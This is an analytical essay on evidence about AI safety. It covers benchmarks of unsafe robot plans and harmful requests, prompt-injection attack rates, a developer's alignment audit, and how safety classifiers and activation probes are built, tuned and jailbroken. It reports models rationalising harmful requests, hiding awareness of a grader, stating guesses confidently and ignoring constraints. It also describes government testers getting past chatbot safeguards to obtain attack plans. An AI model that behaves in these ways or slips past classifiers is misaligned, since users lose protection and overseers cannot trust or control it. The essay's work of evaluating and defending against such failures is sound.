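One such behaviour is noticing a danger that nobody has pointed out. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with plans for robots. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer achieves the goal safely. The model receives a formal description of the scene, which includes the child's position near the table but not the rule that makes leaving the knife there dangerous. A program then checks the plan against that rule, so the verdict doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

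The full benchmark has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison used 1,044 hard ones. Zhang and colleagues measured three rates for each of 23 models. Feasibility, $F$, is the share of plans that achieve the goal, and safety, $S$, is the share that achieve it without triggering a danger. Safety intention, $SI$, is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they achieve the goal. To measure $SI$, the program repairs any unmet conditions that a step needs, runs the step, and records any danger.

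Eighteen of the models were open, with published sizes from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. For every tenfold increase in size, feasibility (planning ability) rose by 26.8 percentage points, safety by 12.0, and safety intention by 4.5. Safety therefore rose 0.45 times as fast as feasibility (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55), and safety intention 0.17 times as fast (0.05 to 0.34).

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple product:

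$$S \approx F \times SI$$

Across all 23 models, the product of feasibility and safety intention accounted for 99% of the variation in $S$. From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-405B, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.2% safe plans for the small model and 27.3% for the large one. Improving feasibility alone would have raised the small model's share to 21.7%, while improving safety intention alone would have raised it to about 0.3%. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on better planning.

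The product also shows why the figure of 0.45 is less informative than it looks. If safety intention had been 45% at every size, safety would have risen at exactly 0.45 times the rate of planning. The slope for safety intention is better evidence, though it may be somewhat too low. A small model's broken plan can avoid danger by accident, particularly since the program skips any action that doesn't exist in the task. This would make small models look safer and hide some of the improvement with size. The team found no mismatch between safety intention and actual safety in 110,001 cases, but that check covers only feasible plans, where the program has nothing to repair. For other plans, the main evidence that the automatic labels are accurate is a manual review of 50 plans, which agreed with them every time.

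The best planners give stronger evidence that planning well and planning safely are separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, yet over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both planned almost perfectly, but 81% of GPT-5's working plans were safe, compared with 57% of DeepSeek's. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to the task descriptions, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety fell by 23 points.

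Three proprietary reasoning models had a safety intention of 71% to 81%, compared with 38% to 57% for the open models. If the open models' trend continued, a model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to reach 81%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods explain the difference. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from only three models whose developers disclose little about their training. The tests also date from November 2025, and they cover mistakes on honest requests, so they concern $e$ rather than $b$.

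### Harmful requests

Sending models harmful requests tests $b$ more directly. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sent 1,128 of them to 19 reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4o divided each chain of reasoning into short pieces and labelled them, for example as inferring the user's intent or as harmful content. The overall score combines ten measures of the reasoning and the answer, and a higher score means safer.

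| Family | Smallest model | Middle of the range | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8 (1.5B) | 42.1 (32B) | 51.4 (671B) |
| Qwen3 | 37.1 (0.6B) | 69.8 (32B) | 54.0 (235B) |

Safety rose with size in both families, but fell in the largest Qwen3 model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model finds a legitimate-sounding reason for a harmful request and answers it. Qwen3-235B recognised the user's intent in time on 71% of requests, compared with 88% for the 32-billion-parameter model. It did not explicitly refuse 80% of requests, compared with 46% for the smaller model, and its answers were much more practical.

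This pattern may be real, but it depends on one model. DeepSeek-R1 has almost three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B and scored higher than every smaller model in its own family. One of the ten measures also counts longer, denser responses as a sign of safety awareness, which is debatable. More generally, models that more often recognised harmful intent gave less risky answers, with a correlation of −0.95. Understanding a request can thus raise $b$, but only if the model acts on that understanding. In cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised harmful intent and still gave their most usable answers.

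*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate the effects of size and training. The benchmark contains 100,440 pairs of harmful requests and images across ten languages. Most of the requests are plain, without elaborate tricks. Only English and Chinese count as high-resource languages, meaning that training data for them is plentiful.

The small Qwen vision-language models answered harmfully in 53.8% of cases in the second generation, 46.5% in version 2.5, and 31.3% in the third. Their average size stayed between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters, so the improvement must have come from changes in data, design or training. Within a generation, larger models did seem safer. In version 2.5, the rate fell from 54.8% at 3 billion parameters to 38.2% at 7 billion, and it was 23.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model in a follow-up evaluation.

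These gains went disproportionately to English and Chinese. When the harm was mainly in the text, the small models' rates were:

| Qwen generation | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.8% | 70.3% | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 |

The models became safer in every language group, but the rate fell by about two thirds in the first group and by half in the other. Shi and colleagues attribute the widening gap to both scaling and newer versions. Their results for larger models suggest that scale is not the main cause. The gap was 2.8 points in the 72-billion-parameter model of version 2.5, smaller than in that version's small models, but 20.3 points in a 32-billion-parameter model of the third generation. Safety training that relies mostly on English and Chinese examples would explain the widening gap better.

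When the harm was mainly in the image, models were more often unsafe in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other languages (31.7%). Shi and colleagues describe a model that understood a harmful request in English and complied, but misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless answer to a different question. A weak model can appear safe because it doesn't understand harmful requests. As its understanding improves, $b$ can fall unless it is trained to refuse them.

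### Size, reasoning and resistance to attack

Models can refuse a plain request more easily than they can resist someone who keeps trying. In one form of attack, called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, includes results from a benchmark of 1,130 such attacks. The AI security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with partners including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It extends an earlier public red-teaming competition in which people tried to make models misbehave.

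Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model was also the hardest to attack. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against it 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for its two siblings. But the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, was 20.8%, so the newer model was barely harder to attack. Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5 stronger than Opus 5 in several dangerous fields, and its rate was slightly higher, at 2.6% compared with 2.0%. The differences between companies were much larger than these, but they may be imprecise because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through public services that may have had some.

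Longer reasoning might help a model notice an attack. Anthropic tested several models with reasoning switched on and off, against attackers that adapted to what worked and had many attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Setting | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
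| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Web browsing | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Reasoning reduced the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, though most of the differences were small. For Opus 4.8, reasoning more than halved the rate in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. More capable models were not consistently safer either. Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7% in web browsing, about 30 times that of the less capable Sonnet 5.

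Other tests of reasoning gave similarly mixed results. In *SafeRBench*, turning reasoning on made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, the middle sizes safer and the largest riskier again. On the robot plans, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's safety by 37 points, mostly through better planning, but lowered the safety of two Qwen3 models by about 5 and 13 points. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply what it learned in training, but also to produce a justification for an unsafe output.

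### What a developer's own audit can show

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. Opus 5 is also substantially more capable than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, so alignment and capability improved together in the Opus line, but they did not across the company's whole range. Anthropic says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and Opus 5 scored better on alignment than Mythos 5, which remains ahead of it in areas such as exploiting software vulnerabilities.

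The audit starts from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. For each, an investigator model plays the users, sets up tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions per model. A judge model, Mythos 5, then scored each session on several dozen qualities, including cooperation with misuse, deception and reckless behaviour.

This design is good for comparing models. All the models face the same scenarios, the number of sessions keeps chance variation small, and an investigator can follow up on odd behaviour that a fixed test would miss. It gives much less information about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose. The company says the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

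A more serious limitation is that the investigators and the judge are all Claude models. Mythos 5 scored Opus 5 as better aligned than itself, so it evidently didn't favour itself, but related models may share blind spots that such an audit would miss. A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than its predecessors, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Analysis of its internal states also found cases in which it was aware of a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment assessment, and Mythos 5 criticised the draft for giving too little coverage to work with several agents and too little weight to internal evidence that Opus 5 makes confident claims and later retracts them.

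Other results in the same document are less favourable, and a single alignment ranking does not show them. Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more, and in training it often stated answers confidently after treating them as guesses in its reasoning. It also ignores explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

The audit also cannot show why Opus 5 improved, because its capability and its training changed at the same time. A better comparison changes the training but keeps the model nearly the same. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, with less training against harmful behaviour, and had them run simulated political influence campaigns on social media. The table gives their median scores out of 32.

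| Helpful-only version of | Suppressing votes | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

The fully trained versions of all four refused. More capable models were generally better at running the campaigns, but safety training determined whether a model would run them at all. But the campaigns openly violated Anthropic's rules, and a model's understanding may matter more when a user disguises the purpose.

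Anthropic also distinguishes alignment from safety in its tests of fallback, which sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. The combined system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some alignment measures, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, because Opus 4.8 can do less damage when it cooperates with a harmful request.

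## How do safety classifiers work, and how much do they stop?

A safety classifier usually picks out the requests that a fallback should handle. A company can also use the classifier to refuse a request or cut off an answer. All these uses are direct attempts to raise $b$, the share of harmful requests that safeguards block, without changing the model that answers. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two generations of its classifiers, both built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where $s$, the damage done by each answered request, is probably highest.

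### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation. The method starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or forbid. (It is separate from Constitutional AI, which trains the main model.) The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and of the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up their production. The allowed entries reduce false positives, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might flag all chemistry.

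The researchers then turned the list into training data. A "helpful-only" model wrote requests for the entries, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known styles of attack, and had a model propose new attacks. They also added harmless requests and answers from outside contractors. When a new danger appears, a developer can edit the list and generate new data instead of waiting for real cases. But the classifier gets little or no training on dangers that nobody put on the list.

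A trained classifier produces a score, so the developer still has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. For the second generation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mostly set this threshold $\theta$ on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations:

$$\Pr(\text{score} > \theta \mid \text{WildChat conversation}) = 0.001$$

Researchers set the classifier to flag one ordinary conversation in a thousand, then measure how many attacks get through. Fixing how often honest users are flagged makes comparisons fairer, because any classifier can catch more attacks if its developer lets it flag more of everything.

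### Stopping an answer midway

The first generation used two classifiers. One scored the request before the main model answered, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it. Chatbots display their answers token by token, so a classifier that needed the complete text would either make users wait or come too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the second classifier to predict, from every partial answer, whether the whole would be harmful:

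$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y = 1 \mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $x_{1:t}$ is its first $t$ tokens. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows quickly as that probability falls. An answer of 300 tokens adds 300 of these penalties. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the classifier's ability to predict the next token, which stabilises training. In use, the system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds $\theta$.

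Stopping is final, so a single stray high score can end a harmless answer. Even when the stop is correct, the user keeps whatever has already appeared. The training labels are another problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that two answers can share an opening and then diverge, one into dangerous instructions and the other into a safety lecture. Training on both pushes the score for that opening towards 50%, even though it is harmless. Their newer detectors are trained with most of the weight on the tokens they score as most likely to be harmful.

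The software around the classifier also matters. In Anthropic's first large test, the classifier flagged harmful content, but a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system.

### What the first generation stopped

That test concerned universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards were meant to stop, and a universal one works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a person without training would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not check them. If 5% of attempts succeeded on any one question and the outcomes were independent, the chance of getting ten questions all answered on the first try would be about one in ten trillion. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because a prompt that works on one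 question works on nearly all of them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, giving them ten CBRN questions and offering rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. But the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a commercial product.

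The researchers then built classifiers that needed less computation, with a new list of rules for chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The main model alone let through 86% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers reduced this to under 5%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

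These results often seem more impressive together than they should, because they come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human effort to break it, but it was the later version that had a tolerable refusal rate. The later version's 95% was also measured on a fixed set of attempts, whereas a person who is refused can try something else.

### Judging the request and the answer together

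Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" is fine advice about bread dough but could be lethal about a medicine. A classifier that sees only the answer can't distinguish these cases, and one that sees only the request can't check what the model will write. Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further and found that attackers could exploit this gap.

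The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one of two attacks and 32% under the other. Somebody who gets past the safeguards may therefore get noticeably worse advice. Cunningham and colleagues were only partly reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could weaken the model less.

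Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone and then rescores the whole exchange after each new batch of tokens in the answer. It needed no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when the researchers gave it both the request and the answer. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model now had to read every answer.

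To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight CBRN questions. For each question, a language model wrote a checklist of points that a dangerously detailed answer would contain. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it drew out at least half as many of these points as an unguarded model would give. The table includes two later designs, which add a first stage that uses less computing power. Computing use is relative to the design with separate checks.

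| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design let attackers get answers to all eight questions at half the usual detail. Attackers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

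### Where the savings came from

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. The two-stage version runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one. If a full pass through the larger classifier costs 1, the first stage costs $c_1$, and a fraction $r$ of the traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

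$$C = c_1 + r$$

If the first stage uses a third as much compute per input as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, $C$ is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of this because it runs on every input. Halving the escalated share would save only 0.05, while halving the first stage's compute would save 0.17.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal states and adds almost no computation. The final version escalates 5.5% of traffic, so $C$ falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction they report. Newer, more efficient classifier models provided much of the remaining reduction.

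The final version costs about 40 times less to run than the single exchange classifier, which was the most expensive design in the comparison, and about 29 times less than the older pair. If the pair still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, as it did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%.

A second stage also makes the first stage's false positives less disruptive, because they only send the exchange to a larger classifier, which the user doesn't notice. Refusing 10% of requests would make the product useless, but escalating 10% would not. The developer can therefore set the first stage's threshold low, and should, because the larger classifier never sees the harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

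### Small numbers

The vulnerability rate fell by about half between the old design and the exchange classifier, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. But these rates rest on 13 events and 2. Suppose the two designs were equally vulnerable. The old one received 695,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 75.5% chance of turning up there. The chance of finding at least 13 of them in the old design would be

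$$P(X \geq 13) = \sum_{k=13}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.755^{k}\, 0.245^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

A difference this large would appear about one time in four even with no real improvement. For the old design against the final version, the probability is about 0.15. Pooling the three newer designs, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, lowers it to about 0.045, which is some evidence that they are better as a group.

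Even the pooled figure is probably too favourable. It combines different systems after the results were known, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way. The designs also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The queries are not independent either, since one person may use thousands of them to refine a single attack. The better reason to prefer an exchange classifier is that it has information the separate checks lack, and the counts are at least consistent with it using that information.

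In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, or about 43 weeks of full-time work for one person, attackers found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the usual detail. The one high-risk vulnerability they did find must therefore have answered six or seven, and it took 30 hours to find. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one every 580 hours or so. A hobbyist would probably give up long before 580 hours, but a well-funded group might not.

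Paid volunteers may also be less skilled than the attackers who matter most. None of them found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is one of the paper's more informative results because it shows that a more skilled group of attackers can succeed where another group failed.

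### Mostly false alarms

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Most of that reduction did not come from the new architecture, since the version of the separate checks in the table already flagged only 0.073%. The final version flags somewhat more than the two designs just before it, so its main advantage over them is that it needs less compute.

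A flag rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. For someone who sends 20 messages a day, it would mean one interruption every 100 days if flags fell evenly on all users, compared with one every 13 days at 0.38%. But few of those flags would be correct, because harmful requests are so rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the classifier catches a share $b$ of these, and it flags a fraction $f$ of all traffic, then

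$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi b}{f}$$

Nobody outside the companies knows $\pi$. Suppose that 50 exchanges in a million are harmful and that the classifier catches 90% of them.

| Flag rate | Flags per million | Harmful | Harmless | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 45 | 455 | 9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 45 | 3,755 | 1.2% |

Both classifiers catch the same 45 harmful exchanges. The stricter one interrupts about 83 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it catches, and the other interrupts about 10. The less strict classifier is assumed to be right about more than 99.9% of harmless exchanges, and the stricter one is assumed to be nearly as accurate, but most of the exchanges either one flags are still harmless. Even with the less strict classifier, a company that suspended accounts on a single flag would mostly suspend innocent people.

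If a blocked harmless request does a tenth of a unit of harm, as assumed earlier, the 455 false positives do about 46 units of harm and the 3,755 do about 376. Catching 45 harmful exchanges outweighs that harm if each would have done more than about 1 unit of damage in the first case, or about 8 in the second. Both thresholds are trivially low for help with a biological weapon, so even the 2025 refusal rate looks justified there.

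### The government's covert tests

The strongest recent evidence that determined users can still get dangerous help comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for the US Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They triggered safeguards on all four platforms but got past them in less than 12 hours on each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, found that all four had supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

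GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports mistakes in the plans, including a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers.

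GAO's twelve hours can't be compared directly with the much longer 30 or 100 hours in Anthropic's tests, because the two efforts measured different things. GAO needed one workable plan, and its investigators filled gaps from outside sources and their own experience, while Anthropic's attackers needed detailed answers to most of a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's published results are also for CBRN weapons, which include neither conventional bombs nor attacks on the grid. GAO concealed which chatbot produced which plan and did not establish which safeguard had failed in each case. Its tests therefore provide little evidence about how well the CBRN classifiers work, and somewhat more about how far a user can get on subjects where the protection may be weaker.

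Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, had tested at only one point in time, and could not use the results to compare platforms. GAO agreed. But the small sample matters less here than it does for the vulnerability rates, because GAO was asking whether such failures were possible on widely used products, and four failures out of four show that they were.

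Anthropic also raised a more serious objection, that GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the chatbots added, which is what $s$ measures. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO's statement that the details "were not novel". GAO argued that the chatbots had produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That estimate is plausible, but IBTimes UK reports that GAO treated measuring the speed advantage as outside the scope of its work.

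GAO's Kevin Walsh said that one company had sorted more than 300 of the investigators' prompts into roughly equal thirds, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The model had given harmless answers to one third, refused another, and redirected the rest towards something safer. Walsh responded that the investigators had still got what they were after. Safeguards can work on most requests and still fail to stop a person, because a person needs only a few requests to succeed.

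OpenAI's own review supports the same point. It judged that three of ChatGPT's responses had fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses it reviewed, fewer than 1% broke the rules. GAO still obtained information it considered usable in an attack. OpenAI also disputed how much of the plan had come from ChatGPT rather than from the investigators. It then ran the old requests through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the three that had led to the substandard responses and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. This is encouraging but has the same weakness as the 95% figure from 2025, because investigators would have changed their approach when the new model refused. Nobody outside the company has verified the result either.

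Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, also said that their safeguards had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI added that its moderation varies by account, and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because any single one can fail. The later layers did little to stop GAO. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Intervening after the user has read an answer can help prevent the next one, but it can't take back the first. This is the main argument for checking answers while the model is still writing them.

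Walsh took the results as evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, which supports the view that output control is the weak point. But he also thought that current technology couldn't work out why someone asks a question. If he is right, the safeguards failed partly because they couldn't interpret questions well enough.

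## How capable must a safety classifier be?

If safeguards fail partly because they misread questions, as GAO's Kevin Walsh suspected, then output control and generative capability are less separate than the control view assumes. Judging chemistry questions requires some knowledge of chemistry, and a classifier gets most of that knowledge from the language model it is built on. If the task requires a lot of knowledge, companies can't improve their classifiers much without better models.

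### False positives on hard chemistry

Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless questions from two standard exams for language models. MMLU covers dozens of school and university subjects, while GPQA has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. The table also includes two samples of real conversations. The figures for these include only the refusals that the classifiers added to the main model's own.

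| Material | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Random Claude conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The average user would rarely notice these classifiers, but a chemist who asked questions at the level of GPQA would have about one in four blocked. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to a "capability limitation", meaning that the classifier doesn't understand the subject well enough. This is plausible, because such a classifier has to rely on cruder signs such as vocabulary, and advanced questions share much of their vocabulary with weapons work.

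A test of this idea compared classifiers of different sizes. For a fair comparison, each classifier's threshold was set so that it caught 20% of attacks. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both exams.

This supports their explanation, but 20% is far below the 95% that the full system caught. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful questions follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. A classifier that catches a share $b$ of the harmful questions then flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones:

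$$f = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b) - d\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Suppose a larger classifier raises $d$ from 2 to 3 (invented values):

| Harmful questions caught | False positives at $d = 2$ | False positives at $d = 3$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22% | 0.006% | 37-fold |
| 95% | 36% | 9% | 4-fold |

The same improvement in the classifier reduces false positives by a much smaller proportion at the stricter setting, so a large fall at 20% would be a poor guide to what a company could expect in production.

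The training data may also explain part of the 26%. The team set the thresholds of its production-style classifiers on everyday conversations and an over-refusal benchmark, neither of which is much like a graduate exam. Adding training examples from the list of allowed content improved robustness by over 40% without increasing the model's size. A classifier built on the pre-trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than classifiers built on its fine-tuned versions, probably because fine-tuning had trained those to judge harm more crudely (for example, to treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous).

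Still, capability has an effect of its own. In a related test of five model sizes with the same training settings and amount of data, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. I think size and data both matter, but these results don't show how much of the 26% is due to each.

### Reading the model's own activations

A larger classifier also costs more to run. The probe in Anthropic's newer cascade avoids most of that cost by using work that the main model has already done. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has computed about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

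$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w^\top \psi_t + w_0, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all layers at token $t$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $w_0$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1.

A single odd token can produce a high score in harmless text, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training:

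$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a total of 8 and the other 15 each have −2, that one token alone gives a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over all 16 is −1.375, which gives about 20%. In use, the system replaces this average with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. When every detector was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size of the small one.

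The probe needs almost no computation of its own. Using Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is a weighted sum of the main model's activations, which is too simple to encode much knowledge of chemistry. It can only pick up distinctions that those activations already contain, so nearly all of the understanding comes from the main model. This is the clearest case of output control depending on generative capability. The model has to interpret a request to answer it, and the probe uses that interpretation to determine whether the model should answer.

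But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Claude Sonnet 4 presumably understands those requests fairly well, so using a probe on a capable model doesn't guarantee few false positives. The detector also has to learn where the developer wants the boundary, and a weighted sum may be too crude for that.

The two kinds of detector make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. On the same data, a probe that passed suspicious exchanges to the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than that classifier by itself, with about a hundredth of the computation. But this result, like the 95% figure from 2025, comes from recorded attacks.

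### A proof that some filters must fail

Probes make it cheaper to use the main model's understanding. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that safety requires something of this kind, because no filter outside the model can be enough. Their main theorem concerns filters that see only the prompt, and it rests on these assumptions:

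- The filter can query the model while it is being developed, but it has no access to the model's internals in use and runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter must accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent prompts, $G$.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

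Under these assumptions, for any such $G$ there is a model that produces harmful outputs and a source $G'$ of prompts that elicit them, such that every sufficiently fast filter $F$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr_{x \sim G'}[F \text{ flags } x] - \Pr_{x \sim G}[F \text{ flags } x]\Big| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small. A filter that flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts will then flag only about 0.1% of these harmful ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

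Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result for slower, more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem shows that a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer can fail to tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model, when harm depends on a standard that neither the filter nor the model can access.

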